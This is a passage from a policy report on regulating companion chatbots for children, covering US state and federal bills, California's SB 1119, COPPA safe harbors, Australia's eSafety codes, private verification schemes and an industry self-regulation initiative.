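Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost them 30. A voluntary scheme worth 70 is then enough to prevent the law. The public ends up with 70 either way, even though the voluntary rule is weaker than the law, and the industry avoids both a stricter standard and the cost of fighting it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found some evidence that the threat of regulation works. Using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for that threat, they found that American firms cut their toxic releases more where membership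 was higher.

The result holds only if the scheme delivers what the public thinks it does. If it appears to be worth 70 but delivers 40, people don't push for stronger rules, and they lose 30. Someone choosing a website in 1999 could see its privacy notice but not what the company did with the data. Similarly, a parent today can see a chatbot's safety badge but not its conversations.

An industry can also raise K, the cost of campaigning for a stronger rule. If lobbying, or a law that is hard to reopen, makes the next campaign cost 60 instead of 30, a scheme worth 40 is enough to prevent it. A federal ceiling raises K for campaigners in every state at once, because they can then win stronger rules only in Congress. So it matters a good deal whether a company spends its money on safeguards or on making campaigns more expensive.

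### Google and the state bills

Early in 2026, legislators in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho considered chatbot bills that closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared the texts that March and found three kinds of changes, all of which helped companies.

Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excused Meta and Google. The bills also limited lawsuits by users, and the strictest left enforcement to the attorney general alone. Most narrowed when a company had to treat someone as a child. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's covered only minors with accounts, so it missed children who used a service without one.

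Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about its role or the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill and that Google worked with lawmakers provision by provision. He also defended the narrow wording, arguing that a looser test would push companies into invasive age checks. Legislators often copy one another, so similar bills don't prove that one company wrote them. But legislators could have copied Oregon's law, which lacks the exemptions, and someone added them to five of the six bills.

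Small chatbot firms would have gained little from the exemption for chatbots inside other services, because the chatbot is their whole product. The limit on lawsuits would have helped them more, because an attorney general with a small staff is unlikely to pursue a company with 400 users, while the family of an injured child might. A firm that never asks users their age would also have benefited from a test based on what it knows about age.

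The companies didn't get everything they wanted. By September 2026, all six states except Arizona had a companion chatbot law, and Colorado's requires reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which wanted a different bill in Hawaii, feared that weak laws would leave legislators feeling "like they did their job". Nobody can test that until someone asks the same legislatures to pass stronger laws.

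### California's two rounds

In September 2025 California's legislature passed two competing bills on companion chatbots. The milder one, SB 243, required disclosure, a crisis protocol and some limits on sexual content for users known to be minors. The stronger one, AB 1064, would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) described a lobbying blitz over both bills. Tech groups preferred SB 243, according to LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025), even though it let injured users sue. Child-safety advocates thought AB 1064 would protect children better, according to Route Fifty's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025).

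Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 that October but vetoed AB 1064, saying its restrictions were broad enough to amount to an unintended ban for minors. His objection had merit, since any chatbot built on a language model is foreseeably capable of a bad reply. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, and OpenAI then each proposed a ballot measure. In January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) called the strongest of its kind in the country. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* noted that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the group's similar bill months earlier.

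Other child-safety and civil-society groups objected to the measure and to its sponsors' approach. California's legislature generally can't amend a voter-approved law unless that law allows it, so a measure that a company had helped write might have been hard to strengthen later. The sponsors had paused it by April, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2023* (2026).

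AB 2023 and its companion bill, SB 1119, brought the measure's framework to the legislature. The April version of AB 2023 would have limited a child to one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent chose otherwise, and required companies to delete the child's chats within 48 hours. A coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce called the bill too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network said it would burden startups disproportionately. A children's law institute at the University of San Diego considered it too weak.

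| Measure | Main idea | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Disclosure and a crisis protocol | Newsom signed it, October 2025 |
| AB 1064 | No companions capable of specified harms for minors | Newsom vetoed it, October 2025 |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | Age checks, parental controls, no simulated romance with children | Sponsors paused it by April 2026 |
| AB 2023 | Risk assessments, audits, default limits for children | Its authors became joint authors of SB 1119 |
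| SB 1119 | The same framework, after months of negotiation | Newsom signed it, September 2026 |

SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in 2025 and whose family blames ChatGPT. OpenAI, which the family sued, supported the law. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that a year earlier the company had backed efforts in Congress to stop the states from regulating AI.

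OpenAI told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the talks. A late amendment narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to Politico reporting cited by Gizmodo. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sought out Newsom before the vote, but nobody has shown that he influenced the change. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week. Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law on the grounds that it doesn't allow users under 18. A companion app with an adult rating might try the same argument, but it would be weak if the app's only age check were a tickbox, because the law requires companies to use the age signal that phones will provide.

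The companies got the weaker law in 2025, and it delayed a stronger one by eleven months. The final law goes well beyond SB 243, with audits and a right for families to sue over some breaches, but it requires "reasonable measures" against harmful output where AB 1064 would have barred the product. The delay was short partly because Newsom had put his promise on record and the threat of a ballot measure remained. People who wanted a privacy law in 1999 had neither a promise like that nor the threat of a ballot measure.

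### Pre-emption from Washington

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the states' chatbot laws. Most of the pressure to override them has come from the executive branch, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its actions. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

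In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which some state AI laws would be overridden where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state law. No court has ruled on the FTC's theory.

The order exempts child-safety laws, which probably protects the core of most chatbot bills, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). Pressure can still weaken state laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its general AI law with a weaker one in May, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued but before any judge decided the cases. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee over AI bills, and some sources said the officials were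 trying to get them to weaken or drop the bills.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state protections for minors or state rules for companies that deploy a model, a group that includes most small chatbot firms. In November, Trahan proposed replacing the override with a federal minimum standard, so that stronger state laws would survive.

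The KIDS Act matters more for companion chatbots because it includes a chatbot bill. Tech Oversight, a campaign group, attributes the act to industry in *44 AGs Oppose the House's Industry-Written KIDS Act*. House leaders then revised it, partly to meet Democrats' concerns about state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reported, and the House passed it in June. A Senate committee has advanced four other proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and Democrats will then control the House.

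The companies' complaint about fifty sets of rules has some merit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape", and a developer working alone can't read a dozen statutes as easily as OpenAI can. A single national rule would help small firms most. This supports having a national rule but doesn't determine how strict it should be.

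### Industry standards or a duty of care

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wants policymakers to encourage shared industry standards on matters such as emotional dependency and talk of self-harm. In ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Alex Ambrose also asks Congress to require phones to offer a "child flag" that parents can switch on, and she supports laws on crisis referrals.

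She objects to vague duties. If a company must prevent "harm" to children and nobody can say in advance what that covers, the company may block honest conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality to avoid being sued. She also wants laws to distinguish companions from general assistants, which would spare ChatGPT some duties but still cover companion apps.

Ambrose's examples of good practice are weaker than her argument. She cites Meta's restrictions on AI characters for teenagers and OpenAI's system for predicting age. Each is an internal measure that the company can change on its own, and both companies have far more engineers than most companion app makers. She calls on industry coalitions to turn such practices into a common baseline, but doesn't explain what would make a firm with two staff adopt it.

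The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. In the group's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Allie Maloney argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments when they get in the way of growth. She would also require companies to test their products for risks to minors and publish the results.

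As evidence, Maloney writes that companies have followed only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. She links to a Fast Company article, and the study behind it is almost certainly *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. They scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using a detailed list of actions that each commitment implied. The average score was a little over 50 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

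Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero. The average score of about half is therefore better read as the share of promised actions with public evidence than as the share of promises kept. That still supports Maloney's argument, because a promise nobody can check gives legislators little reason to wait. It is weaker evidence about withdrawal, since a single round of scoring can't show whether companies once did more. None of the 16 companies was a small firm that rents its model from someone else.

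Maloney notes that even if the large companies keep their promises, teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. A duty of care is also weak against small firms if courts enforce it only after a child has been hurt, because a tiny company can't pay much. Maloney's proposal for testing before release suits small firms better, provided somebody checks that they did the tests. The over-blocking that worries Ambrose is a real drawback of a broad duty, but a narrower law can reduce it by naming the features and responses it covers, as several states have done.

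### What rivals may not agree

Shared standards like those Ambrose proposes must also comply with competition law. American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions alone are no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional engineering society's rule that barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

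The National Association of Broadcasters had a television code that limited advertising, including during children's programmes. The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit over the code in 1979, and the association abandoned the whole code after a judge found one of the advertising rules illegal in 1982.

Courts usually judge safety standards more leniently, weighing their benefits against the loss of competition. Companion firms could probably agree on a common helpline message or a method for testing crisis responses. An agreement to stop characters from messaging absent users would be riskier, because firms compete on that feature. Each of the main model suppliers may generally refuse to serve a particular app on its own, but a joint refusal could look like a boycott. This is one reason the strictest private rules have come from single companies such as Apple.

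Congress can exempt companies from antitrust law so that they can agree on shared rules. In 1990 it gave television companies a three-year exemption to agree on how to handle violence, and in 1993 the main networks announced that they would put warnings before violent programmes. Chatbot companies could ask for a similar exemption to agree on stricter rules, but developers who did not join the agreement could carry on as before.

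## Does a regulator behind the scheme change the result?

Competition law limits what rival chatbot firms can agree on, and no agreement binds a developer that doesn't join. Co-regulation is meant to solve these problems by putting a public regulator behind the industry's rules. The United States has used it for children's privacy since 2001, and Australia now applies it to companion chatbots. Some American campaigners want the state to license private companies to test chatbots.

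### Safe harbors for children's privacy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 covers websites and apps that are aimed at children under 13 or that knowingly collect personal information from them. Operators must notify parents and get verifiable consent before collecting a child's data. The law also lets industry bodies write guidelines and ask the FTC to approve them, an arrangement called a safe harbor. The law treats a company that joins an approved programme and follows its guidelines as compliant, and in most cases the programme reviews and disciplines the company in place of a formal FTC investigation.

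A safe harbor programme's guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's own rule. According to Mintz's *FTC Approves Another COPPA Safe Harbor Program* (2014), the programme must also review each member's information practices thoroughly at least once a year, punish members who break the guidelines, and resolve consumers' complaints. The public can comment on applications. When kidSAFE applied, some commenters doubted that it could make its members comply, and kidSAFE changed its plans before the FTC approved it, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC Approves Sixth COPPA Safe Harbor Program*.

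The ESRB, CARU and TRUSTe all won approval in 2001, and by 2021 there were seven programmes. The programmes collect fees from their members, which Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, called "a clear conflict of interest".

The FTC approved Aristotle International's self-regulatory programme in 2012. Early in 2021, FTC staff warned the company that it might not be monitoring its members properly, and after an inadequate reply they said they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, and the FTC announced the programme's removal on 4 August (Millar and Marshall, 2021). It was the first removal of a programme in two decades. Aristotle's members lost their legal protection, but the FTC did not say how many of them had broken the rules.

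PRIVO, a rival programme, said that Aristotle's model relied on voter data and that PRIVO had warned against such repurposed tools when Aristotle first applied. PRIVO had a commercial interest in saying so, but if its account is right, the FTC heard the objection, approved Aristotle's programme anyway and took about nine years to act.

TRUSTe's record is worse than Aristotle's in one respect, because TRUSTe failed while approved by a regulator and kept its approval. It was already running an approved children's programme in the years when, by the FTC's account, it skipped its promised annual checks. In 2017 TRUSTe paid New York $100,000 after the state's attorney general found that it had not properly checked children's websites for third-party tracking software. Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's general privacy seal, which had no regulator behind it, were more often untrustworthy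 than other sites. His finding can't show what FTC approval added, but it shows that a certifier with a lax general seal could also hold federal approval.

The best test of the programmes came from outside them. For "Won't Somebody Think of the Children?" (2018), Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 popular free children's Android apps and recorded what data each one sent and to whom. A majority potentially violated COPPA, mostly through third-party advertising and tracking code. Few of the apps belonged to a safe harbor programme, and potential violations were common among those that did, so membership was a poor guide to conduct. These are suspected breaches, because the software could detect an identifier leaving the phone but not whether a parent had consented in some other way.

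Until recently, programmes did not have to publish their membership lists, so it was hard to work out what share of children's apps they covered or to compare members with non-members. In 2025 the FTC amended its rule to make the programmes publish these lists and report to the agency in more detail, but the amendment didn't change who pays the programmes. Researchers can now repeat Reyes's comparison across every programme.

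Safe harbor membership is also worth most to companies that expect the FTC to notice them. A firm with 400 users and little chance of an investigation gains almost nothing from protection against one, so it has little reason to pay a fee and submit to a yearly review. It must still obey COPPA, but in practice nobody checks whether it does. The reviews cover only data practices, so an app for young children could pass them even if its character pleaded with a child to stay.

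### Australia's codes bind everyone

Under Australia's Online Safety Act, the eSafety Commissioner can ask industry associations to draft a code for their part of the internet. If she finds that the draft provides "appropriate community safeguards", she registers it. The code then binds every company in that part of the industry that serves Australians, even if the company doesn't belong to an association or know about the code. If the draft is too weak, she can write a binding standard herself, as she did for two parts of the industry in 2024.

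That power seems to have mattered for chatbots, because the industry would otherwise have adopted its weaker drafts. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked for codes on pornography, self-harm and other age-restricted material in July 2024, and industry submitted drafts in February and March 2025. In April she told the associations that the drafts didn't do enough about companion chatbots that simulate sexual interactions with children. She registered three of the nine codes in June. According to AEI's *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), she registered the other six, including the one that covers companion chatbots, on 9 September.

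The code for chatbots first requires a qualified person to assess in writing how likely the service is to produce sexual, self-harm or violent material and how many children use it. A high-risk service must check users' ages and keep minors out. A medium-risk service must either check ages or add, and regularly test, safeguards that stop the material. According to eSafety, companion chatbots must also provide crisis and mental health information. Providers must take complaints, employ trust and safety staff and report on their compliance each year. For a two-person company, the paperwork may be a heavier burden than the safeguards against harmful material.

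The codes also place duties on gatekeepers. App stores must ensure apps carry suitable ratings and must check a user's age before allowing the download of an 18+ app. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) points to a less obvious duty in clause 11, which covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and Microsoft's cloud marketplace. These platforms must include terms requiring customers to follow Australian law and the code, enforce the terms, take complaints and report to the regulator. Clause 11 therefore applies to the open-weight models that a small firm can download when a commercial supplier turns it away, but not to copies that have already been downloaded.

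The maximum penalty of A$49.5 million applies to a company that breaches a direction to comply, so the regulator generally has to find a violation and order the company to stop before that penalty can apply. A developer willing to fix its product when told to can therefore wait for the order, much as an advertiser in Britain can wait for an ASA ruling.

### Leaving Australia

eSafety could seek penalties of up to A$825,000 a day from Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI if they ignored the questions it sent them in October 2025. By the following March, when the age-restricted codes had come into force, all four had changed something or promised to.

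| Company | Change for Australian users |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | Added age checks and removed chat from its under-18 version |
| Chub AI | Blocked Australian users |
| Chai | Ended free chat and required a subscription |
| Nomi | Promised further age checks |

This is a better response than the ASA got from its six chatbot advertisers, two of which never replied. But it doesn't show how often firms comply with the code, because the regulator chose the four companies. The regulator reported that the changes followed its notices, but didn't attribute them to the code's penalties. Character.AI was also restricting minors elsewhere, under pressure from American lawsuits. A subscription requirement doesn't verify age, although a child without a bank card will find it harder to get past. Nomi had promised its change but not yet made it.

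Chub AI's departure from Australia fits the condition set out earlier for when a single firm will comply. A foreign company weighs the cost of the safeguard against what it earns from Australians, which is very little for most companion apps. Character.AI had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia in mid-2025, compared with more than 20 million worldwide in 2026, so Australia accounted for under 1 percent of its audience. A small firm with the same proportion would lose about 1 percent of its customers by blocking Australia and might lose far more by checking everyone's age. Blocking protects Australian children who don't use a VPN, but not children in other countries. Leaving would cost firms more if the market were larger or if several countries had similar rules.

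The clearest enforcement under the age-restricted rules involved a different product, AI "nudifying" services. On 26 June 2026 the Commissioner said that three of these services had withdrawn from Australia after enforcement action (Digital Policy Alert, *eSafety Commissioner issued statement confirming three AI powered nudifying services withdrew*, 2026). These companies also left the market instead of changing the product.

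To find out whether children are safer, the regulator would have to measure their use again. Its survey of Australian children found that 8 percent had used an AI companion, or an estimated 200,000 children. That figure can serve as a baseline because it comes from children's answers rather than companies' reports about themselves. A second survey would also count children who had moved from the four named companies to apps that never received a notice.

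Australia's Parliament has already gone beyond the codes. On 25 November 2026 it passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to assess risks in writing every year and protect under-18s from harmful material (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The law covers providers of AI chatbots. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that a government-backed amendment by the independent MP Kate Chaney extended the definition of harm to children to include chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. The amendment doesn't ban children from using chatbots.

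Some of the Act's powers are already in force. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that the Commissioner can now issue blocking notices against apps and websites designed or mostly used to make fake nude images. Blocking works even on a company with no assets to pay a fine, because it cuts off the company's customers. No equivalent power over companion chatbots has been reported.

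### What each set of rules leaves out

Fraser and colleagues compared the Australian code clause by clause with two American state laws from 2025 (New York's first companion law and California's SB 243) and with OpenAI's safety rules for ChatGPT. They call OpenAI's approach self-regulation, although it consists of one company's internal rules.

| | Australian code | New York and California, 2025 | OpenAI's own rules |
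|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Harmful material a service can produce | Chatbots that simulate companionship | Unhealthy use of ChatGPT |
| Age checks | Required for high-risk services | None | Software estimates age |
| Talk of suicide | Crisis information | Detection and referral to crisis services | Referral, calmer models, alerts to parents |
| Reminder that it is an AI | Not explicit | Required, with different triggers | Not a main feature |
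| Emotional dependence | Few explicit measures | Reminders | Steers users towards other people |
| Outside oversight | Yearly reports to the regulator | Lawsuits, and in California yearly reports | Little |

The code is strongest on age checks and oversight and weakest on manipulative engagement. It covers listed kinds of harmful material, so a character that makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off may not break it, because no single message is pornographic or encourages self-harm. OpenAI's rules address this kind of dependence more directly, but the company can change them at any time.

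Small differences in wording also decide who has to comply. New York's law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" work such as research, while California's exempts only those used solely for such purposes. California's law clearly covers ChatGPT, but New York's may not. The code avoids that dispute because its coverage depends on what a service can generate.

Fraser and colleagues write that both the California and New York laws let victims sue. Fathom, an American group that campaigns on AI governance, calls California's the first companion chatbot law to include a right to sue. New York's law took effect earlier, so the right probably exists only in California.

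They judge the Australian code to be the most balanced of the three approaches and a promising template, because industry's knowledge goes into the drafting and a regulator can enforce the result. They acknowledge that regular contact may leave a regulator too close to the companies, and that yearly reports can turn into box-ticking. They also argue for a general duty of care, which would go further than the code by covering harms that no list anticipates. Their study is based on legal texts, so it can show which duties exist but not which ones companies follow. One of the three authors, Raffaele Ciriello, discloses an honorary advisory role with eSafety.

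### Paying a private company to check

Australia relies on a public regulator with enough staff to read the reports and follow up with the companies. Fathom's *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots* describes an American proposal to hand much of the checking to private bodies called independent verification organizations. The state would set outcomes, such as that a chatbot must not measurably increase users' emotional dependency or displace their real-world social life. Licensed organizations would turn the outcomes into tests, run them, and keep monitoring products after they pass.

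California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a version of this idea. The state would designate the private bodies, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in a lawsuit over injury or damage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar bargain for companies that build the most advanced models. A developer would volunteer for oversight by a private body and, in return, could not be sued for harm its customers caused by misusing the model.

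Ball prefers private bodies to a central government regulator, which he expects to adapt too slowly. Several private bodies could try different methods and compete on cost and standards. He aims the scheme at large developers partly because there are few of them, which makes them easier to oversee. Small chatbot firms number in the hundreds, so they would be harder to oversee.

Fathom applies the idea to companion chatbots and acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of emotional dependency. It argues that setting an outcome would create pressure to develop one. That may be true for the field as a whole, but testing a single small product would remain difficult. Fathom cites a four-week MIT Media Lab trial as showing that heavy daily use led to greater loneliness. The trial randomly assigned people to types of chatbot and conversation but let them choose how long to spend, so lonelier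 people may have used the chatbots more.

A verifier could run a trial comparing people given a particular app with people who went without it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small but worthwhile effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, it would need around 390 people in each group. The total, about 780, is nearly twice the number of users Campo's site had, and the developer could change the model the day after the trial ended. For firms like Campo's, a verifier would have to check features and scripted conversations instead.

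The legal protection also gives such firms little reason to join. It is worth only as much as a lawsuit could otherwise take from them, which is close to nothing for a developer with $100 a month in revenue. Large companies with money to lose would have the most reason to volunteer, along with companies that expect to be sued, which is a problem of adverse selection.

### Will verifiers compete by being lenient?

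If developers choose and pay their verifier, and every certificate brings the same legal protection, the cheapest and most forgiving verifier has an advantage. Fathom expects the opposite, a "race to the top" in the quality of testing. That could happen if parents, app stores or insurers could tell a strict certificate from a lax one and cared about the difference. Parents can't easily tell the difference for a product whose conversations they never see.

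The privacy seals of the 2000s are a discouraging precedent, because the stricter BBBOnLine closed while TRUSTe survived. BBBOnLine may have closed for reasons other than its strictness, but TRUSTe's lax standards didn't drive its customers away.

Ball's plan relies on government oversight to prevent a race to the bottom, including the power to revoke a negligent verifier's licence. Losing approval hurt Aristotle's customers as well as Aristotle, which gives companies a reason to avoid a verifier that looks likely to lose its licence. But customers will worry about that risk only if the government checks verifiers often, and the FTC removed only one programme in twenty years.

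Another remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that already had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the plants cut their pollution.

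The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that how an auditor is paid affects what the auditor reports, but it changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. Gujarat's plants also had no choice about being audited. A chatbot developer in a voluntary scheme could leave if it was assigned a strict auditor, so the same reform would work best if the law required every firm above a certain size to be tested. The smallest firms could pay into the fund in proportion to their revenue and face random checks.

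### When a weak duty makes the product less safe

Most American chatbot laws place their duties on the company that offers the chatbot, and few include much about the company that made the underlying model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical model to show how this can go wrong. A model maker first decides how much safety to build in, and an app firm then adds more. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each pays for the safety it adds, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount.

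In the simplest version, the payoffs are

model maker: s × b − a²

app firm: (1 − s) × b − (b − a)²

where a is the safety the maker builds in, b is the safety of the finished product and s is the maker's share of the revenue. Suppose they split the revenue equally. With no regulation, each company adds safety until one more unit would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. That happens at 0.25 for each, so the product reaches 0.5.

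Suppose a law requires the app firm to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the product already achieves. The maker stops investing, because the app firm must make up the difference. Doing all the work costs the app firm 0.2401, just under its revenue of 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The maker earns more than before, and the finished product is slightly less safe than without the law.

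| Rule, with revenue split equally | Safety from the maker | Safety of the product | Maker's payoff | App firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| App firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Maker must reach 0.5 and app firm 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, where both companies have duties, the product is twice as safe and both earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't have reached this outcome by a private promise, because once the maker had built in 0.5, the app firm could earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25 by adding only 0.25, leaving the maker with 0.125. The maker can foresee this and won't make the investment. A law that holds both companies to their part removes the incentive to do less, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

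Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak duty on the app firm alone will backfire whenever the two companies share the revenue. A duty at or above the level the product would have reached anyway can't backfire in this way. The range of duties that backfire is wider when the maker takes a larger share of the revenue.

The model has no data behind it, and it leaves out important features of this market. It assumes that an app firm either obeys the law or shuts down, but a real firm may ignore the law and hope that nobody notices. It also assumes that the maker of the underlying AI model cares about the revenue from the app. A large supplier with thousands of business customers won't redesign its AI model because of one companion app, though it might if a whole sector of customers had to meet the same duty. The maker of a free open-weight model earns nothing from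 the app, so it has no investment to withdraw in response to a duty on the app firm.

The model is most useful for showing that a duty on the app firm alone can leave the smallest company doing all the work, even where the supplier could have done part of it more cheaply. A supplier could, for example, build crisis detection once for every app that rents its AI model. The Australian code shares out some of the work by covering generative AI models as well as chatbots. Its clause on model-sharing platforms only requires them to enforce their terms of use, not to make the models they host safer.

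## What schemes exist for chatbots, and whom would they bind?

Most American plans for chatbots, unlike Australia's code, are not backed by a regulator. One such plan, the AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative, aims to write safety rules for the whole industry. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation (CISR), the foundation of BBB National Programs, started it in late 2025.

### The AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative

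In *AI Chatbot Companions*, Mary Engle, who heads policy at BBB National Programs, argues that companies cannot solve the problem individually because children can evade parental controls, open new accounts or switch apps. She considers legislation slow and patchy, and wants leading AI companies to set standards together and accept outside checks.

In *AI Companion Tech Governance*, a conference presentation of 7 May 2026, Engle, Atleson and Evans (2026) doubt that chatbot laws will survive a free-speech challenge, since courts have blocked several social media laws. This is the best argument for a private code, because the First Amendment limits governments. Companies can agree to ban guilt-tripping farewells without risking a ruling like the one that stopped the Texas app store law.

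The plan has two phases. In the first, CISR would bring together chatbot developers, companies that use chatbots in their products, psychologists, AI safety researchers and advocacy groups. They would agree on a list of harms, ways to measure how often each occurs, and standards for how a chatbot should behave. They would also advise officials drafting legislation.

In the second phase, CISR would publish the safeguards, ask companies to adopt them and set up a "third-party accountability structure". The presentation does not describe that structure. It could work like BBB National Programs' advertising councils, whose staff investigate and publish decisions. CISR's earlier scheme for AI hiring tools instead gives vendors a framework for certifying themselves, according to BBB National Programs' *Emerging Programs and Initiatives*. Self-certification for chatbots would have the same weakness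 as the app stores' questionnaires.

Both phases were still labeled "Proposed" in May. CISR does not appear to have published any agreed safeguards by early December 2026. It still describes the meetings in the future tense on its page about the initiative, where it invites companies to fill in a form.

CISR hasn't published a list of members either. It mentions "major brands" and "AI companies" without naming any, so outsiders can't tell whether a small chatbot firm has joined. The only company names come from the initiative's predecessor, a working group on children and AI that included staff from Hasbro and Nickelodeon, neither of which is a small chatbot firm. In October 2025, BBB National Programs (2025) announced that leading brands from that group would continue in the new initiative, but didn't name them.

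The participants may also struggle to agree. Corbin Evans, one of the May speakers, works for the American Psychological Association, whose recommendations included "No anthropomorphizing", meaning that a chatbot shouldn't be made to seem human. A toy company could accept that rule for a homework helper, but a companion app would have to give up its product to do so. The group would therefore have to drop the rule to attract companion firms.

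### A risk matrix for brands

The working group has finished one document, BBB National Programs' *Generative AI & Kids* (2025). CARU, BBB National Programs' children's unit, led the 15-month project with companies in toys, games, food, streaming and advertising technology. Its matrix covers eight areas of risk, from misleading ads to mental health. For each, it lists what could go wrong, questions a company should ask itself, and steps to reduce the risk.

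Several of the matrix's recommendations match the safety norms for companion chatbots. It advises companies to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine, filter content by age, turn off notifications that nudge children to return, and keep children's data out of AI training. It also suggests using age signals from the device. But its advice to companies doesn't cover how a chatbot should respond when a child talks of suicide. Engle acknowledges in *From Protecting Kids Online to Regulating AI Companions* that the working group did not design the matrix specifically for chatbots.

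The matrix is voluntary and offers "considerations and best practices". CARU can enforce its older guidelines on advertising and children's data. In May 2024, BBB National Programs (2024) warned companies that it would apply those guidelines strictly to AI, and the Buddy AI case followed. The guidelines protect only children under 13, so they don't cover a 15-year-old using a romantic chatbot.

The matrix could reach some small firms through their customers, because it advises brands to vet their AI vendors and review vendor contracts. If a toy company made the safeguards a condition of its contracts, a small firm supplying the toy's chatbot would have to meet them, much as chemical manufacturers made distributors accept audits. A developer who sells an AI girlfriend directly to the public has no business customer to impose such a condition.

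CISR also plans to publish checklists and toolkits, which might help small firms more than a badge would, since some state penalties are substantial. Protzmann, the initiative's project lead, notes in *AI Chatbot Companions* that Oregon lets injured users claim $1,000 per violation and that Georgia can seek up to $10,000 for each knowing violation. Those laws apply whether or not a developer has joined a scheme.

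### Workshops

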